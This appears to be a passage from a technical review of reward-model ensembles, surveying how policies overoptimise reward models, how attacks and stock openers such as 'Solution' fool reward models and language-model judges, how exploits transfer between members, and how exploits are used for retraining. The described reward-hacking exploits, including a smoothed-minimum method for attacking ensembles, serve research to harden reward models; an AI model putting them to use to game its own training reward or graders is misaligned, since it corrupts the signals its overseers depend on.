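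Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement between ensemble members during PPO, which gives more direct evidence of one-member exploits. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards responses that only some members rated highly.

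Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little. Validation loss did not predict robustness. The member with the highest loss was not overoptimised in best-of-n, while others with lower losses were. Choosing members by their accuracy on held-out pairs may therefore leave out the most useful ones.

The design probably favours ensembles because it flips labels at random, and different training runs can fit random errors differently. Human annotators make systematic errors, such as preferring longer answers, which every member of an ensemble can learn.

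### Exploits that every member accepts

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They compared five-member ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning seeds. Members had 3 billion parameters, and the ensembles averaged their members' scores. The table gives the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the selected response above one from the starting policy.

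| Scorer | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed on both tasks. When a prompted language model judged the results instead, this advantage was significant for summaries but not for assistant replies. The pretraining seed affected which text each member was trained on as well as its starting weights, because no pretraining run completed a full pass through its corpus.

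These ensembles still failed under stronger optimisation when their members were small. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models of 220 million parameters and weakened the KL penalty on the summary task from 0.03 to 0.01. The larger reward model's score for the resulting policy fell from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single reward model, from −0.46 to −1.31 with an ensemble of different fine-tuning seeds, and from −0.34 to −0.82 with different pretraining seeds, which gave the most diverse ensemble and the smallest drop.

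They then identified five habits that policies developed even when they trained against the pretraining ensemble.

| Task | Habit | Size of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant replies | Answering in lists | About 50% of replies, against about 8% in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Writing longer summaries | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Copying from the post | The longest sequence shared with the post doubled |
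| News summaries trained for factual consistency | Writing shorter summaries | Length fell rapidly |
| News summaries trained for factual consistency | Leaving out numbers | The share of outputs with numbers fell rapidly |

The last two habits resemble the empty opening sentence that the Qwen process reward model gave a perfect score, because a short summary without figures also makes few claims to check.

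Eisenstein and colleagues measured how far these features moved from the preference data. A list is sometimes the best format, so the figures don't show how many of these responses were bad. The ensemble in this test used the mean of its members' scores. Only three of the five members, used alone, produced policies that wrote lists about half the time, so using the minimum score might have led to fewer lists. It would have been much less likely to stop the news summaries from getting shorter, because every member's policy also shortened them.

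They attribute this to all the members extrapolating in the same way. Suppose longer summaries were slightly more popular in the preference data, and three members learn to add 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 points for each extra paragraph. After ten pointless paragraphs, the gains are 10, 11 and 9. The members disagree more than before, but far too little to offset their shared error. The minimum has risen by 9 and the mean less one standard deviation by about 9.2, so both rules keep rewarding length. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 would reverse the trend only after 150 paragraphs.

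### Which rule works best

Coste and colleagues favoured the minimum and the variance penalty, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse overall. With their 3-billion-parameter pretraining ensemble, the win rate on Reddit summaries was 90.0% for the mean, 89.5% for the mean minus standard deviation, 88.9% for the median and 88.3% for the minimum. With the smallest members, the mean (72.1%) was slightly below the minimum (72.7%) and the mean minus standard deviation (73.1%).

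The strength of the search explains part of this. A set of 64 responses rarely includes one with an enormous error in a single member's score, so an ensemble helps mainly because averaging reduces noise. The minimum loses some of that benefit because it uses only one score. Large errors in one member are more likely among 12,500 responses or after thousands of PPO steps, so protecting against them matters more. But search strength can't be the whole explanation, because in one of Eisenstein and colleagues' PPO comparisons on assistant replies, with the smallest members and a weak KL penalty, the mean of the pretraining ensemble reached 1.22 and the mean less standard deviation only 0.64.

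A newer comparison also favours the mean. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) used PPO to train policies against four-member ensembles and against their own method. Their method trains several expert sub-networks inside one reward model, then averages their weights into a single ordinary network. GPT-4.1 nano judged the policies' answers in pairs. The strongest version of their method won 22.0% of comparisons with the policy trained on the mean and lost 17.6%, and the rest were ties. Its lead was wider against the variance penalty (23.9% to 13.7%) and widest against the minimum (28.3% to 11.5%). A weaker version lost to the mean but beat the other two rules.

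The reward models in that comparison were poor, however. On one helpfulness test, the single model chose the preferred answer in only 44.6% of pairs, which is below chance, and the ensemble using the mean did so in 55.0%. When members are this noisy, averaging out their errors may matter more than scoring conservatively. The results support using the mean for light selection among a few dozen answers, and testing a conservative rule before any long training run. Although the minimum is harder to fool in theory, these results don't show that it is safer in practice.

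### Ensembles that share a backbone

Fu and Xue measured a fourfold slowdown with four separate members, and all the members have to fit in memory during training. Several teams have therefore tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from one large network.

The cheapest design keeps a single transformer, the backbone, and gives each member only its own final layer, called a head. The backbone turns a prompt and response into a vector of features e(x, y), and member i computes

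rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · e(x, y)

where wᵢ is a list of a few thousand weights. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained three such heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and took their minimum. Under PPO, the gold reward was similar to that of three separate reward models, and both approaches avoided much of the decline that a single model suffered. The shared version also needed only one pass through the preference data, while they trained each separate model for three.

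We can learn little about a deliberate attack from this similarity. If a bad response produces the same features as a good one, every head gives both the same score, and no aggregation rule can separate them. Even when the features differ, the attacker only needs a change in e that raises all three weighted sums. Heads trained on the same pairs and features are likely to have similar weights, so a change that raises one sum will usually raise the others. Separate backbones might represent the bad response differently.

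In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) anticipated part of this problem, warning that a shared transformer may considerably limit diversity. Their alternative gives each member a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights that modifies the backbone, so the members' features differ slightly. They used three members based on a 7-billion-parameter model. The adapters matched three separate models in best-of-n and gave the best results under PPO. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the adapters averaged 4.35 and the heads alone 4.20, with reported uncertainties of 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference could easily be chance. Combining the members' scores by their mean worked about as well as using a lower confidence bound, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean.

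Another approach drops disagreement altogether. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from one reward model's features:

U(x, y) = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

The matrix M summarises the features of all the responses in the preference data, and b is a constant. U is large when a response's features point in a direction that the data rarely covered. An attacker would then have to find bad responses with familiar features, instead of bad responses on which members agree. (The "adversarial" part of the method is a pessimistic choice of reward function during training. It does not involve an attacker that writes responses.)

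Zhang, Ton and colleagues compared an uncertainty estimate from a single 7-billion-parameter reward model with the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models. On the Reddit summaries, the ensemble's disagreement did not rise steadily as the proxy's score diverged from the gold reward, even with five models. The single-model estimate tracked the gap better. Policies penalised with that estimate also beat those penalised with the ensemble's disagreement, by 64% to 26% on summaries and 39.5% to 31% on assistant replies, according to a mix of GPT-4 and human judgements. Model size complicates both results. The researchers suggest that the 3-billion-parameter models were too small to learn the preferences well, and the winning policies were also trained with a larger reward model.

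Fu and Xue's merged model avoids the slowdown completely, but an attacker then faces a single reward model. It produces only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise, however diverse the experts were during training. Its gold reward also peaked and then fell, although it stayed well above that of an ordinary reward model.

### Training an attacker on the combined score

A brief literature search found no published study that trains a dedicated attacker on the combined score of a reward model ensemble, though it could have missed one. Bukharin and colleagues showed that, for single reward models, a dedicated attacker finds exploits that ordinary training misses. So an ensemble that shows no overoptimisation after 3,000 steps of PPO could still be fragile.

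The experiment would be straightforward because most existing searches need only a score. An auditor could replace the target's score with the ensemble's and leave the rest of the method unchanged. The number of scores grows with the number of members. With a five-member ensemble, an average masked-model search would need about 62,000 scores instead of 12,400, and a full TOMPA run would need about 3.8 million instead of 768,000.

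Gradient-based searches need one adjustment for the minimum. Its gradient comes entirely from the lowest-scoring member, so an edit that raises that member's score may push another's below it. A smooth approximation avoids some of this back-and-forth:

−(1/τ) · log(e^(−τr₁) + … + e^(−τrₖ))

Here τ controls how closely the formula follows the true minimum. For the one-member exploit with scores of 6.0, −0.5 and −0.4, setting τ to 1 gives the members weights of about 0.1%, 52% and 47% in the gradient. The search therefore tries to raise the scores of the two members that still score the response low, and the member it has already fooled has almost no effect on the search.

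To measure what the ensemble adds, the auditor should also run the same attack on each member alone, with the same number of candidate responses, and have a judge from outside the ensemble confirm the exploits. If the attack succeeds almost as often against the ensemble's minimum score as against single members, the members probably share most of the errors the search can find. If it succeeds much less often, a second run with more candidate responses would show whether the ensemble blocks the exploits or only makes them slower to find.

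Research on image classifiers gives some reason for pessimism. He and colleagues (2017) found that an attacker who accounted for every part of a defence built from several weaker ones could still fool it with small changes to an image. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences by designing an attack for each. One of these defences trained the members of an ensemble to differ from one another. In both studies, the defences had looked stronger against attacks not designed for them.

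The analogy to image attacks is limited because text changes one whole token at a time, while an image attacker can adjust every pixel slightly and follow the gradient directly. The image attacker also knows that the new label is wrong, because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. But editing a response can change how good it is, so a search that raises all five members' scores may have found a better answer.

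## Testing whether an attack on one member fools the others

An auditor who has attacked an ensemble's members one at a time can score each exploit on the members it wasn't designed to fool. An exploit transfers if it also fools one of those members. Counting the exploits that transfer shows how often the members share an error.

### Filling in a transfer matrix

The auditor first runs the same search, with the same budget, against each member, and has people or an outside judge confirm that the resulting responses are bad. Every other member then scores every confirmed exploit. For exploits found against member i and tested on member j, the transfer rate is

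T(i → j) = share of exploits with rⱼ(x, y) > rⱼ(x, y′)

where y is the exploit and y′ is a better, ordinary answer to the same prompt x. The criterion compares two scores from the same model because scales differ between reward models.

The matrix needs a control, because reward models also overrate some bad responses that no search produced. It also needs a reward model that the search used neither as a target nor as a filter for the exploits. In this invented example, the auditor attacked A, B and C and held out D.

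| Source of the bad responses | Fool A | Fool B | Fool C | Fool D (held out) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search against A | 100% | 46% | 14% | 15% |
| Search against B | 41% | 100% | 12% | 13% |
| Search against C | 13% | 11% | 100% | 38% |
| No search (control) | 12% | 10% | 11% | 12% |

A and B seem to share many errors, since exploits against either one fool the other about four times as often as ordinary bad responses do. Exploits against C fool A and B barely more often than these controls do, but another reward model, D, makes many of the same errors as C.

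With five members and 200 exploits against each, the test takes 8,000 scores, including those for the ordinary answers. That is fewer than a single masked-model search needs on average. Small samples can mislead, because even if none of 50 exploits transfers, the true transfer rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%.

### How Adv-RM's search affects its transfer result

Bukharin and colleagues tested how well Adv-RM's attacks transferred between their three public targets. They report some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This suggests that an ensemble of the three would block most of the attacks, but Adv-RM's search method makes weak transfer more likely. The attacker earns a large reward when a comparison model gives its output a low score, and for two of the three targets that model was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which is also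 one of the models in the transfer test.

| Target of the search | Tested on Skywork 27B | Tested on Nemotron 70B | Tested on Nemotron 340B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork 27B | – | Search rewarded low scores | Not used in the search |
| Nemotron 70B | Not used in the search | – | Not used in the search |
| Nemotron 340B | Not used in the search | Search rewarded low scores | – |

The effect is strong in the earlier filtering example, where an exploit that scored 0.5 on the target had to score below −1.76 on the comparison model. If scores are normally distributed, such an exploit outscores fewer than 4% of ordinary answers on the comparison model, so it will almost never transfer, however many errors the two models share.

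The finding of no transfer between the Nemotron models rests on two tests, one in each direction, and the search biased the test from the 340B model to the 70B model. The test from the 70B model to the 340B model is fairer but may still be somewhat biased, because its comparison model was an in-house model from NVIDIA, which also developed both Nemotron models. If the in-house model resembles the 340B model, rewarding low scores from the in-house model also favours low scores from the 340B model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found substantially higher error correlations between models from the same developer, so it is surprising to find no transfer at all between the Nemotron models.

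Each row of the matrix also covers only a narrow range of weaknesses. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that Adv-RM's exploits are not very diverse, and the one they highlight for the 340B model is leaving out punctuation. If most of that model's exploits are similar, their failure to transfer mainly shows that the other two models don't overrate unpunctuated text.

A search that uses only the target's score would avoid the selection effect. Zhang and colleagues ran such a search, TOMPA, against two Skywork reward models with different base models and found different patterns of gibberish for each. They don't report scoring either model's gibberish on the other model. The difference in patterns doesn't show whether the gibberish would fool both models, because a search reinforces whichever high-scoring pattern it happens to find first, and the other model might have given that pattern a high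 score too.

### Flaws written without a search

Fixed test sets are another way to avoid the selection effect, because nobody chooses their bad responses using a reward model's score. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called RewardHackBench. It has 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a "hacked" one that contains a deliberate flaw.

Two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good responses for 784 of the pairs, which concern law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good response to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The hacked responses are only 1% longer on average, so a preference for length can't explain much of the failure on these pairs. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark of general instructions.

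Liu and colleagues tested eight public reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on 967 of the pairs. Each model scored the good response higher in between 67.5% and 84.1% of pairs. The table gives the share of pairs on which the most and least robust models in each category did not score the good response higher.

| Flaw | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake or unsupported authority | 10% | 45% |
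| Missing or reversed reasoning | 11% | 34% |
| Siding with the user or dropping caveats | 14% | 37% |
| Answering a different question | 8% | 53% |
| Polished writing that hides an error | 12% | 28% |

The lowest rate is also the upper limit on how often a flaw could fool all eight models, because a response that fools them all must fool the most robust one. This limit varies a lot within these broad categories. One type of fake authority fooled the smallest Skywork model on 66% of pairs but the largest InternLM2 model on less than 2%, so an ensemble that took the minimum of those two scores would be well protected against it. Removing hedges such as "may" or "in most cases" fooled every model on at least 23% of pairs, and one of them on 79%. The models could share a large weakness to this change, though the rates don't prove it.

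The published rates don't show whether the models fail on the same pairs. RM-Mistral and FsfairX, for example, have different base models but failure rates within 7 percentage points of each other in all five categories. On the 226 pairs where the hacked response answers a different question, RM-Mistral failed 119 times and FsfairX 105 times, so they could have failed together on anywhere from 0 to 105 pairs. An auditor who uses RewardHackBench should therefore keep each model's result for every pair and count how many models each hacked response fools.

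These tests also involve no optimisation, so they give little evidence about whether an optimised attack would transfer. An exploit found by search might depend more on one model's peculiarities, or it might trigger a stronger version of an error that all the models make.

### Phrases that fool several judges

The clearest evidence of transfer comes from language models prompted to act as judges. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that are given a question, a reference answer and a response, and output whether the response matches the reference. When they trained a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, the policy collapsed into producing only openers such as "Solution" and "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct.

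That training neither rewarded nor penalised the policy for fooling other judges, so trying the openers on those judges is a fair test of transfer. Zhao and colleagues added translations of "Solution", punctuation marks and a blank space to make ten strings, and tried them on five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them. MATH is a set of high-school mathematics problems.

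| Judge | "Solution" on MATH | "Thought process:" on MATH | All ten strings, all five sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B (source of the openers) | 88.6% | 87.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 88.7% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.9% | 89.3% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 22.3% | 14.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 32.2% | 23.8% | 12.4% |
| o1 | 9.9% | 10.8% | 6.0% |
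| General-Verifier | 0.6% | 55.2% | 9.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

On VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B judged 94% and 92% of the answers correctly, so these failures don't come from judges that accept almost anything.

The attack did not transfer better within a model family. The Llama judges accepted the ten strings more often than the Qwen judge that first rewarded the openers, while a smaller Qwen model accepted them far less often. Training one model on another's verdicts didn't guarantee transfer either. Multi-sub RM, a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on verdicts by Qwen2.5-72B, rejected almost all of the strings on MATH, probably because those verdicts were on ordinary answers, which the larger model usually judges correctly. One judge like this would be enough to block these strings in an ensemble that accepts a response only when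 every member does.

The General-Verifier row shows why an auditor should test several exploits. This judge rejected "Solution" almost every time but accepted "Thought process:" more than half the time, so testing only one string would mislead the auditor about how well attacks transfer to it.

Several votes from one judge can't replace an ensemble. If a judge accepts an empty answer 70% of the time, a majority of five independent votes accepts it 84% of the time. Zhao and colleagues combined five votes with a prompt to reason before answering. On GSM8K, the average rate at which Qwen2.5-7B accepted the strings rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. But across all five sets, the larger Qwen model's rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, so the effect isn't consistent. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of voting from that of reasoning.

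Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, deliberately tested transfer. They searched for a phrase that would raise the score of any text it followed, using only FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model. They tried every word in an English word list, kept the one that raised the average score most, then repeated this for the next word. A four-word phrase raised the average overall score for dialogue replies from 2.93 to 4.63 out of 5.

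They then had Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 score texts with the phrases added. All three gave much higher scores when they rated how well a reply continued a conversation. Transfer was weaker when the more powerful models rated overall quality, and results on news summaries were mixed. So the abstract's claim that the phrases produce maximum scores regardless of the text holds for only some of the tests.

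For GPT-3.5, shorter phrases sometimes worked better than longer ones. Raina and colleagues suggest that the later words may exploit quirks specific to FlanT5-xl. If so, an auditor who tests only the final, highest-scoring exploits will underestimate transfer, and should also test some from earlier in the search.

The phrases were much less effective when FlanT5-xl compared two texts instead of scoring one. The attacked text's average chance of winning rose from 50% to between 51% and 57%, and Raina and colleagues didn't test whether these phrases transferred. An ordinary reward model scores each response separately, which is closer to the more vulnerable setup. But both studies attacked prompted language models, so their transfer rates may not apply to trained reward models.

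### How often all the members fail together

Suppose an ensemble of five members uses the minimum score, and each member fails on 20% of attempts. If their errors are independent, all five fail together on

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.032% of attempts

Now suppose that 10% of attempts trigger an error that all five members share, while each member's total failure rate stays at 20%. In the remaining 90% of attempts, each member must then fail independently with probability 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11.1%. All five fail together on

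0.10 + 0.90 · 0.111⁵ ≈ 0.100, or 10% of attempts

This is more than 300 times the rate for independent errors, even though each member looks just as robust when tested alone. The same calculation with smaller shared errors shows that little of the change appears in a transfer matrix.

| Attempts that trigger a shared error | Transfer rate between any two members | Attempts that fool all five | Chance of at least one joint failure in 100 attempts |
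| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20% | 0.032% | 3% |
| 1% | 23% | 1.0% | 64% |
| 5% | 37% | 5.0% | 99% |
| 10% | 56% | 10.0% | Over 99.9% |

Even if the members' errors are independent, the transfer rate is 20%, because each member fails on 20% of attempts. If the members share an error in 1% of attempts, the transfer rate rises by only three points, which a test with 200 exploits could easily miss. But that shared error makes it about 32 times as likely that all members fail together.

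The 5% row corresponds to a correlation of 0.21 between any two members' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) measured the same average correlation among ten language-model judges and calculated that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Their judges graded ordinary responses, so the correlation under attack could be quite different.

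However, correlations between pairs of members don't determine how often all the members fail together. Imagine two ensembles of three members, each tested on the same 1,000 attempts. In both ensembles, every member fails 200 times and any two members fail together 60 times, so every transfer rate is 30%. In the first ensemble, the same 60 attempts fool all three members. In the second, each pair of members has its own 60 attempts, and no attempt fools all three. The two transfer matrices are identical, but only the first ensemble ever fails under the minimum rule. Afrin and Shihab cite a proof of this general point. The auditor therefore has to count how many members each exploit fools.

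A patient attacker can succeed even if the errors really are independent. With a joint failure rate of 0.032%, the chance of at least one joint failure in 10,000 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.00032)^10,000 ≈ 96%

On average there would be about three. Tamber and colleagues' larger search budget allows up to 131,072 candidates for a single response, but these are variants of one another, not independent attempts. If ensemble members fail independently, they will rarely all fail on the same attempt, but a search needs only one joint failure, provided the attacker can recognise and keep it.

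### Reading a low transfer rate

Low transfer helps a developer who trains a policy against one member and uses the others only to screen the policy's finished responses, because exploits that fool only the first member will mostly fail the screening. The transfer matrix measures this situation directly, as long as the search didn't reward low scores on the other members.

Low transfer from one member, A, to the others is weak evidence that a policy trained on the combined score won't fool them all. A search against A isn't rewarded for finding errors that A shares with the other members, so it mostly finds whichever of A's errors are easiest to exploit. Suppose that only 1% of those exploits fool every member. A sample of 100 would contain none of them 37% of the time, and the transfer matrix could show almost no shared errors. Training on the minimum score would reward that 1% and make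 it more common with each update. Policies trained on combined scores have learned shared errors before. Eisenstein and colleagues observed very short news summaries, and *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* reports reasoning templates that most evaluators endorsed although the solutions were wrong.

An auditor can also use the held-out member here, by attacking the combined score of four members and testing the results on the fifth. If most of the confirmed exploits fool the fifth member, the weakness is probably common to reward models of that kind, and adding another similar one won't help much. If few do, adding the fifth member would block these exploits, but the auditor would then have to repeat the attack on all five, because the new search could find different exploits.

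A response that every member scores highly may simply be good, so several people should judge it independently before the auditor counts it as a shared failure. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of identifying shared failures. Language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated grader, as measured against human ratings. The cause could be shared training, unstated grading conventions, or disagreement among the human raters, and the data weren't enough to distinguish between them.

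## Retraining on the failures found

A confirmed exploit is a response that the reward model scored too high, so a developer can use it as training data. Developers usually filter the exploits, label them, mix them with the original preference data, retrain the reward model and search again. Adv-RM and REFORM work this way, although REFORM stops after one round. Tamber and colleagues instead alter texts during training and penalise the reward model whenever an alteration raises the score.

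| | Adv-RM | REFORM | Tamber and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the text | Trained attacker | Guided decoding | One new edit per response in each batch |
| Basis for the label | Very low score from a comparison model | Which policy proposed the tokens | The text is an altered copy |
| Amount added | About 1,000 pairs | About 10% more pairs | An extra term in the loss |
| Rounds | Two | One | Continuous within one training run |

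### Filtering exploits and building pairs

Adv-RM collects the responses its attacker wrote throughout training and keeps those with an above-average target score and unusually high disagreement. Each becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair if it outscores the preferred one. The preferred response is an ordinary answer from the starting model that the target scores above the average for that prompt, which reduces the chance of labeling a poor answer as preferred. Suppose ordinary answers average 0 on the target and the preferred one scores 0.4. An exploit that scores 0.3 can pass the filter but isn't paired with that answer, because the target already ranks the two correctly.

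REFORM selects the 5% of existing training pairs with the lowest loss, those the reward model ranks correctly with the most confidence. Pathmanathan and Huang chose these pairs because earlier work had found that low-loss examples strongly influence what a reward model learns. Guided decoding then generates a good and a bad variant for each pair. REFORM keeps a good variant if the reward model scores it below the original rejected response, and a bad variant if the reward model scores it above the original chosen response. Each variant it keeps forms a new training pair with the response it was compared against, with the good variant labelled as preferred or the bad variant as rejected.

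This selection is strict. If the chosen response scores 4 points above the rejected one, the pair's loss is only 0.02, and a bad variant counts only if it scores more than 4 points above the original rejected response. If the variant scores 1 point above the chosen response, the new pair has a loss of 1.31 under the old model.

The published dataset sizes probably don't reflect REFORM's filter. One dataset grew from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs and the other from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are 10%, not the 5% the paper mentions. Adding two variants for every selected pair would produce a 10% increase, so the counts reflect the filter only if every variant fooled the target. That is unlikely, since Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their search didn't find a falsely high-scoring bad response for every prompt.

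### Mixing the pairs with the original data

Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. In the gold-model setting, they found that adding more pairs led to worse policies. They hypothesize that Adv-RM's exploits aren't very diverse, so a reward model overfits to them. If most exploits lack punctuation, for example, the model can get hundreds of pairs right by learning one rule about punctuation, and more pairs strengthen that rule without addressing other weaknesses.

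The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. A developer could test it by keeping the total at 1,000 pairs and varying how many kinds of exploit they contain. The best number of pairs probably also depends on the size of the original dataset, so 1,000 is a starting point for experiments rather than a general rule.

Pathmanathan and Huang also tried fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs alone, which takes less compute. The table shows how often each version of the model ranked ordinary test pairs correctly.

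| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Original reward model | 68.75% |
| From scratch on original and new pairs | 67.01% |
| Fine-tuned on new pairs only | 51.51% |
| Fine-tuned on new pairs, with a penalty for changing the model's features | 52.32% |

With 512 test pairs, neither fine-tuned model's accuracy is distinguishable from guessing. This may not be due to fine-tuning itself, because only the model trained from scratch saw the original data alongside the new pairs. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that the missing data was the cause. They fine-tuned eight existing reward models on mixtures with three or five general preference pairs for every pair from RewardHackBench. Average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark for reward models, never fell by more than 0.6 points. However, they used only about 157 exploit pairs, and some of the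 models barely changed, so a larger mixture might do more harm.

Liu and colleagues' own method, HARVE, avoids retraining. It edits w, the weights in the reward model's final layer. For each kind of flaw, they take the pairs that fooled the model and average the difference in features between the hacked and the good response. These averages are directions in feature space, and the method changes the weights along them:

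w_new = w − α · P · w

P picks out the part of w along those directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 1, the score no longer depends on those directions. Liu and colleagues used held-out development pairs to choose strengths between 1.10 and 2.50, so every edited model penalises features it used to reward. At 2.50, the weight along those directions is −1.5 times its original value. HARVE corrected the targeted flaws better than fine-tuning did in all eight models, but an edit this strong could also lower the scores of good responses that share the features.

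### Penalising edits that raise the score

Tamber and colleagues don't need a stock of exploits. During training, they make one altered copy of each response in the batch, using a random edit, a gradient-guided HotFlip swap or an inserted sentence. The altered copy ỹ should not outscore the clean response y, so they add a squared hinge penalty to the ordinary loss:

penalty = w · max(0, r(x, ỹ) − r(x, y))²

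In this formula, w is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the clean response scores 1.2.

| Score of the altered copy | Increase | Penalty with w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | None | 0 |
| 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3.2 | 2.0 | 4.00 |

An increase four times as large incurs sixteen times the penalty, so training concentrates on the worst failures. The penalty falls to zero when the two scores are equal, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss on a preference pair is still 0.69 at that point and keeps pushing the scores apart. The hinge is therefore gentler when an edit does no real damage, because it lets the altered copy tie with the original.

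Their combined recipe also perturbs the token embeddings. It adds a small random change, limited to a radius ε, then takes one gradient step that makes the model more likely to rank the pair wrongly. The model has to rank the pair correctly with both the clean and the perturbed embeddings:

loss = ranking loss on clean text + ranking loss on perturbed embeddings + 2 · penalty

The factor of 2 keeps the penalty in proportion because the ranking loss now appears twice. Each response receives only one of the three kinds of edit, chosen at random, to save computation. Training a 3-billion-parameter reward model this way took about 9 hours on four H100 GPUs.

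Tamber and colleagues chose the medium values of w and ε that gave the lowest ranking loss on ordinary development data, and also tried weaker and stronger settings. The medium setting therefore best preserves normal accuracy, and a developer who cares more about robustness might choose a stronger one. The team also tested training the model to give paraphrases similar scores, but left this out of the combined recipe because it added little robustness.

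The altered copies differ from the originals by a single step, whereas Tamber and colleagues' attacks chain up to 512 steps. Several edits might raise the score together even if none does so alone, and the penalty would miss this. However, the gradient-guided edits target the model's current weights, so they adapt as the model changes, while Adv-RM's pairs stay fixed until the next round.

### Searching again

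After the first retraining, Bukharin and colleagues train a new attacker against the new reward model, add the new exploits to the enlarged dataset, and train the reward model from scratch again. They stop after two rounds, when the attack no longer succeeds. Without the earlier exploits in the data, the retrained model could become vulnerable to them again.

The two rounds triple the A100 GPU time needed for RLHF, from 224 to 672 hours. The total matches the time for two attackers (384 hours), three 8-billion-parameter reward models (96) and one final policy (192). That leaves no time for training a comparison model, so a developer who doesn't already have one should expect to use more.

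A failed attack is harder to interpret in later rounds than in the first. Every new pair teaches the target to give a low score to a response that the comparison model already scored low. Retraining should therefore make the two models disagree less, even on responses that the comparison model underrates, and Adv-RM can only find responses on which they disagree. Repeating the search with a different comparison model would help to rule out that the attack failed only because the two models had come to agree.

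### When an exploit is really a good answer

Adv-RM and REFORM can create thousands of pairs because no person has to label them. But some of the answers they treat as exploits may be good, just unusual. Suppose a user asks whether to refrigerate honey, and the attacker writes one correct sentence. The target rightly scores it highly, but the comparison model scores it very low because it was trained on the ratings of annotators who liked long answers. The sentence passes Adv-RM's filter and becomes the rejected answer in a pair with a longer, ordinary one. Retraining on that pair teaches the target the comparison model's preference for length.

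Adv-RM's results indicate how often such mistakes might happen. In the ablation, filtering raised the strict success rate from 73.3% to 92.9%, so in 1,000 pairs it would cut the number of rejected responses that aren't clearly terrible from about 270 to about 70. Most of those 70 would still be labeled correctly, because a rejected response only has to be worse than its partner. About 99% of the attacks passed that standard test, which leaves around 7 wrong labels. Human raters confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks on the three public reward models, so as many as a fifth of the labels could be doubtful. Some of these may be ties, since raters could judge two responses to be similar in quality.

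Random mistakes at these rates do limited damage. If a random 7% of the labels are wrong, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the ordinary answer scores 2.6 points above the exploit. With 21% wrong, that gap is still 1.3 points. Systematic mistakes are worse, and Adv-RM's are likely to be systematic because they occur where the comparison model scores good answers too low. If that model scores short answers too low, most of the mislabelled responses will be short, and the target can learn the same bias.

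REFORM's filter can increase the share of wrong labels, because it keeps a variant whenever the target contradicts the label, even if the target is right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 variants are labelled correctly, and the target misranks 360 of those 900. The other 100 are mislabelled, and the target ranks 80 of them correctly. The filter keeps 440 variants, of which 80 are mislabelled, so the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 18%.

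One of Pathmanathan and Huang's examples shows how hard the labels can be to judge. A user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The original rejected response suggests dirt, cat litter, or crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction. REFORM's "good" variant is a refusal full of spelling mistakes, which the reward model scores far below the original response. The refusal is safer, but it treats a mostly harmless question as dangerous. Training on many such pairs could teach the reward model to favour needless refusals. The language-model judges might not detect this, because they rate how harmful a response is, not how useful.

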